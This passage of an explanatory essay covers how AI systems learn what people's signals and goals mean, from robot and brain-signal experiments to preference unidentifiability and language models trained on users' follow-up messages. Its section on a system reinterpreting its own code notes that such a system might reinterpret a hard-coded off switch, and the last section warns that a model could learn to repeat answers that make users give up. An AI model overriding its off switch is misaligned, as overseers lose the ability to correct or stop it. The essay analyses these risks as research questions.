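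The announcement breaks the tie because it is wrong whichever room she wants. The round button must therefore mean "wrong", so she wants the kitchen. If she had wanted the study, she would have pressed the round button for both a right action and a wrong one.

The robot can allow for slips by using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | signals) ∝ P(goal) × Σ P(code) × Π P(signal | code, whether the action suited the goal)

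The sum runs over the two possible codes. Suppose both goals and both codes start out equally likely, and she presses the button she intends 90% of the time. The robot's belief that the goal is the kitchen is still 0.5 after two steps, but rises to 0.89 after the third. Its belief that square means "right" rises to 0.90, so it learns the task and the code together.

### Words, clicks and brain signals

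The same approach can work without a list of possible codes. *The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) describes a vault that a person opens without typing the digits of its code. The screen colours some digits yellow and the rest grey, and she presses a button for the colour of the digit she wants. In the harder version, the buttons have no colours and she decides privately what each one means. Another version lets her click anywhere on the screen. In an earlier robot project, a person could say "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect.

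Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, applied the method to brain signals. Eight people watched a cursor move around a grid of 25 squares and judged silently whether each action was right, while electrodes recorded their brains' responses. For each possible target, the system labelled the responses as that target implied, then tested how well it could predict each one from all the others:

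P(signals | target) ≈ Π P(signal *i* | its label under that target, all other signals and labels)

A wrong target mixes up the two kinds of response, which makes them harder to predict. After reaching a target, the system relabelled the earlier signals and used them as training data for the next target. The first target took 165 steps on average, and later ones took about 60.

The researchers also used the recorded signals to simulate ordinary calibration followed by control.

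| Average over 500 steps | Learning the code during the task | Calibrating first (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the first target | 165 | 306 |
| Correct targets reached | 6.88 | 3.97 |
| Wrong targets reached | 1.50 | 0.10 |

Skipping calibration saved time, but about 18% of the targets the cursor reached were wrong. Results varied widely between people. One person reached 16 correct targets and two wrong ones, while another reached two of each. Iturrate and colleagues suggest that a few minutes of ordinary calibration could complement their method, which seems sensible for any device that could hurt someone by moving to the wrong place.

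The researchers also gave the system some help interpreting the signals. They knew that brain responses to errors are stronger on average, and used this to choose between mirror-image interpretations. The cursor could also indicate that it had arrived, like the robot in the corridor. Without such help, the researchers expect the system to have trouble telling targets in opposite corners apart. A person who changed her mind on the way to a target could also greatly slow the system or corrupt its labels.

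Grizou and colleagues, in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014), state a more basic assumption, that the person and the machine share a prior over possible tasks and meanings. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), the robot also has something it already understands, either a reward function or a teacher's evaluative feedback, and uses it to learn which action an unfamiliar gesture refers to. If the robot in the corridor already knew that it should go to the kitchen, it could work out what the square button meant from a single press, as long as its owner made no mistake.

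### The same behaviour from opposite goals

The announcement in the corridor was useful because the robot assumed that its owner used the same code throughout. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what a system can infer if it assumes nothing about how a person chooses. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents her goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour and includes her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many combinations of reward function and planner would produce it.

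The formula for a person who usually picks the better option is a small example. Its probabilities depend only on β times the reward, so reversing the sign of both leaves them unchanged. With the earlier numbers, an owner who minds the robot touching her carpet and has a β of 1 says "stop" 73% of the time. So does an owner with the opposite wishes and a β of −1, which means she tends to pick the option she likes less.

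| What she might want | How she might choose |
|---|---|
| The robot off her carpet | Usually picks what she likes better |
| The robot on her carpet | Usually picks what she likes less |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Always picks what she likes best at that moment |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |

All four rows can describe the same person. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Further observation can't help, because they assume the system already has a full description of what she would do in every situation. Whatever the system then does for her, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some goal she might have.

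Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of her behaviour can be used to generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The explanations in the last two rows add almost nothing to that description, so they are among the simplest available. The explanation in the second row needs only an extra instruction to reverse two signs, so it is about as simple as the first. Measures of simplicity that also count a program's running time don't solve the problem.

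They also argue that any realistic explanation must be longer than the strange ones, because it has to specify a person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and a critic could reasonably doubt it. But even if a realistic explanation were very short, its reverse would be about as short, so choosing the simplest explanation still wouldn't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

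### What the designer has to assume

People infer what others want all the time and often agree with one another, so the result does not show that such inference is impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that a designer has to build such assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, into the system.

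The most common assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Requiring β to be positive rules out the contrary owner. But this assumption treats mistakes as random, and many human mistakes are systematic. Other researchers model specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, and infer a person's biases and preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising method that starts with a model of a roughly rational person and adapts it to fit someone's systematic errors.

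Another proposal is to examine how a person reaches a decision. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and he can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. Two opposite goals could explain the call. She might want the money and have worked out that she will probably win, or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will.

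If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but would have to know that a variable named after the cards referred to the cards. For a human Alice, the observer would have to work out what her brain activity represents. In practice, people would watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, which works because they already make many assumptions about her.

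Words don't avoid the problem either. If Alice says that she wants the money, the observer has to assume that she is sincere.

### Signals about how to read signals

A designer who has to supply assumptions about people may get them wrong. Abram Demski's research agenda, *Learning Normativity*, assumes that no feedback is perfect. He wants a system to be able to reinterpret any signal later, including what people tell it about how to interpret their signals.

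Suppose the owner's "stop" has raised the robot's belief that she minds the carpet from 0.5 to 0.86. A week later, she mentions that she says "stop" to every machine. If the robot is sure she means this remark, the belief should return to 0.5. If it thinks she is as likely to be joking as serious, the belief should fall to about 0.61. The robot can make these revisions only if it has kept the word as well as the conclusion it drew. A system that updates its weights after each signal and then discards the signal can't easily do this.

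Her remark is also a signal the robot has to interpret. She may exaggerate when she talks about herself, and if she admits this, the robot has to decide how seriously to take the admission. Nobody can give feedback at every level of this regress. Demski argues that great uncertainty about how to learn makes learning at the lower levels almost impossible. If the robot has no idea what to make of her remarks about her habits, it can't use them to interpret "stop".

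Demski therefore wants systems to share feedback between levels. If the robot finds that its owner exaggerates about mud, it could expect her to exaggerate about her own habits too, without a separate correction. He also wants people to be able to give feedback on a system's reasoning, since they can often see that something is wrong even when they can't write a reward function for what they want. He warns against giving this job to a separate overseer inside the system, because nobody's feedback would then reach the overseer.

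Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, finds problems with each proposed way of managing the regress. A system could learn to translate what people say into what they mean, but it would have to learn this from feedback it can't fully trust. It could apply one principle at every level, such as preferring simple explanations, but it would then need feedback on how to apply the principle. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is another reason to doubt that simplicity would be enough. A system could also accept feedback about how it judges, but the result would depend heavily on how it judged at the start.

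The review doesn't count this as a flaw, because a research agenda is meant to set out open problems. Demski also tested one technical approach, recursive quantilizers, against his own requirements, and it fell short on reinterpreting feedback.

### The program as a message

Wentworth suggests that a system could also reinterpret its own source code, treating it as a message from its programmers. If a line of code rewarded mud on the carpet, the system would work out what its programmers had probably meant to write and do that instead. To do this, it would need to be able to examine and change itself. Wentworth claims that, for some range of initial errors in the code or in the model of people, such a system would still converge on what its programmers intended.

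A simple calculation can illustrate such a region of correctable errors. Suppose a faulty line leaves the robot undecided about whether its owner hates mud or likes it, and she tells it ten times that she hates it. If the robot assumes that each statement is true with probability *q*, the odds that she hates mud are multiplied by

(*q* / (1 − *q*))¹⁰

| Assumed chance that a statement is true | Belief that she hates mud |
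|---|---|
| 0.9 | Almost 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 |

If a person's statements are true 90% of the time, a robot that assumes 60% has a poor model of her but still reaches the right conclusion. A robot that assumes 40% becomes confident in the wrong conclusion, and each further correction makes it worse. Wentworth hopes more detailed toy models could show which errors a system can recover from.

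He accepts, as a trade-off, that a system that may override everything has no fixed assumptions to fall back on, so it has to start inside the region. A robot that could reinterpret its own code might also reinterpret a hard-coded off switch.

Besides a good enough model of people, a designer would need goals that carry over when the system builds a successor, and ideally tests or proofs that the parts work as intended. Wentworth thinks the biggest obstacle is pointing the system at human values, because nobody yet knows what kind of mathematical object such a pointer would be.

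### Learning from what users say next

Language models don't have to learn from scratch what people's signals mean, because they have already learned from text how people complain and say thank you. Developers can therefore have a model interpret a user's next message as feedback on its last answer. These messages could provide far more feedback than ratings do, and they are less ambiguous than silence.

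*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model replies, "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she had asked for only yes or no. The method then shows the model her complaint and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each part of its answer. Training makes the model more likely to write the parts whose probability rose and less likely to write those whose probability fell. For example, if the complaint lowers the probability of continuing after "YES" from 60% to 5%, training makes the model less likely to continue next time, even without a complaint.

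In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), the deployed model rereads its conversations after each round and classifies the feedback on each of its actions as positive, negative or neutral. The method doesn't use a stronger model for this. It assumes that people express this kind of feedback in a fairly limited range of ways, so a model may be able to recognise a complaint about a task it can't yet do.

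Long conversations contain plenty of such feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations and found feedback in more than half of those messages. This need not conflict with the much lower rate that Sharma and colleagues cite for ChatGPT, since their figure counts whole conversations. People may also keep talking to a chatbot because it hasn't yet given them what they want.

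But the paper's title describes this feedback as "noisy as a learning signal". One difficulty is that positive feedback tended to follow poorly written prompts, so a developer who reinforced the answers users liked would be training on many poor prompts. The researchers therefore concentrated on negative feedback. A model can misjudge how widely even a clear complaint applies. "I said YES or NO only" is good evidence of what that user wanted from that answer, but a model trained on it may become too brief with people who would have liked an explanation.

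When the same model interprets the complaint and learns from it, a misreading may also go unnoticed. The robot in the corridor could rule out the study because the owner's signals would then have been inconsistent. The same check would not catch a language model that always mistakes a polite "never mind" for satisfaction, because the mistake is consistent, and the model will learn to repeat the answers that made people give up.
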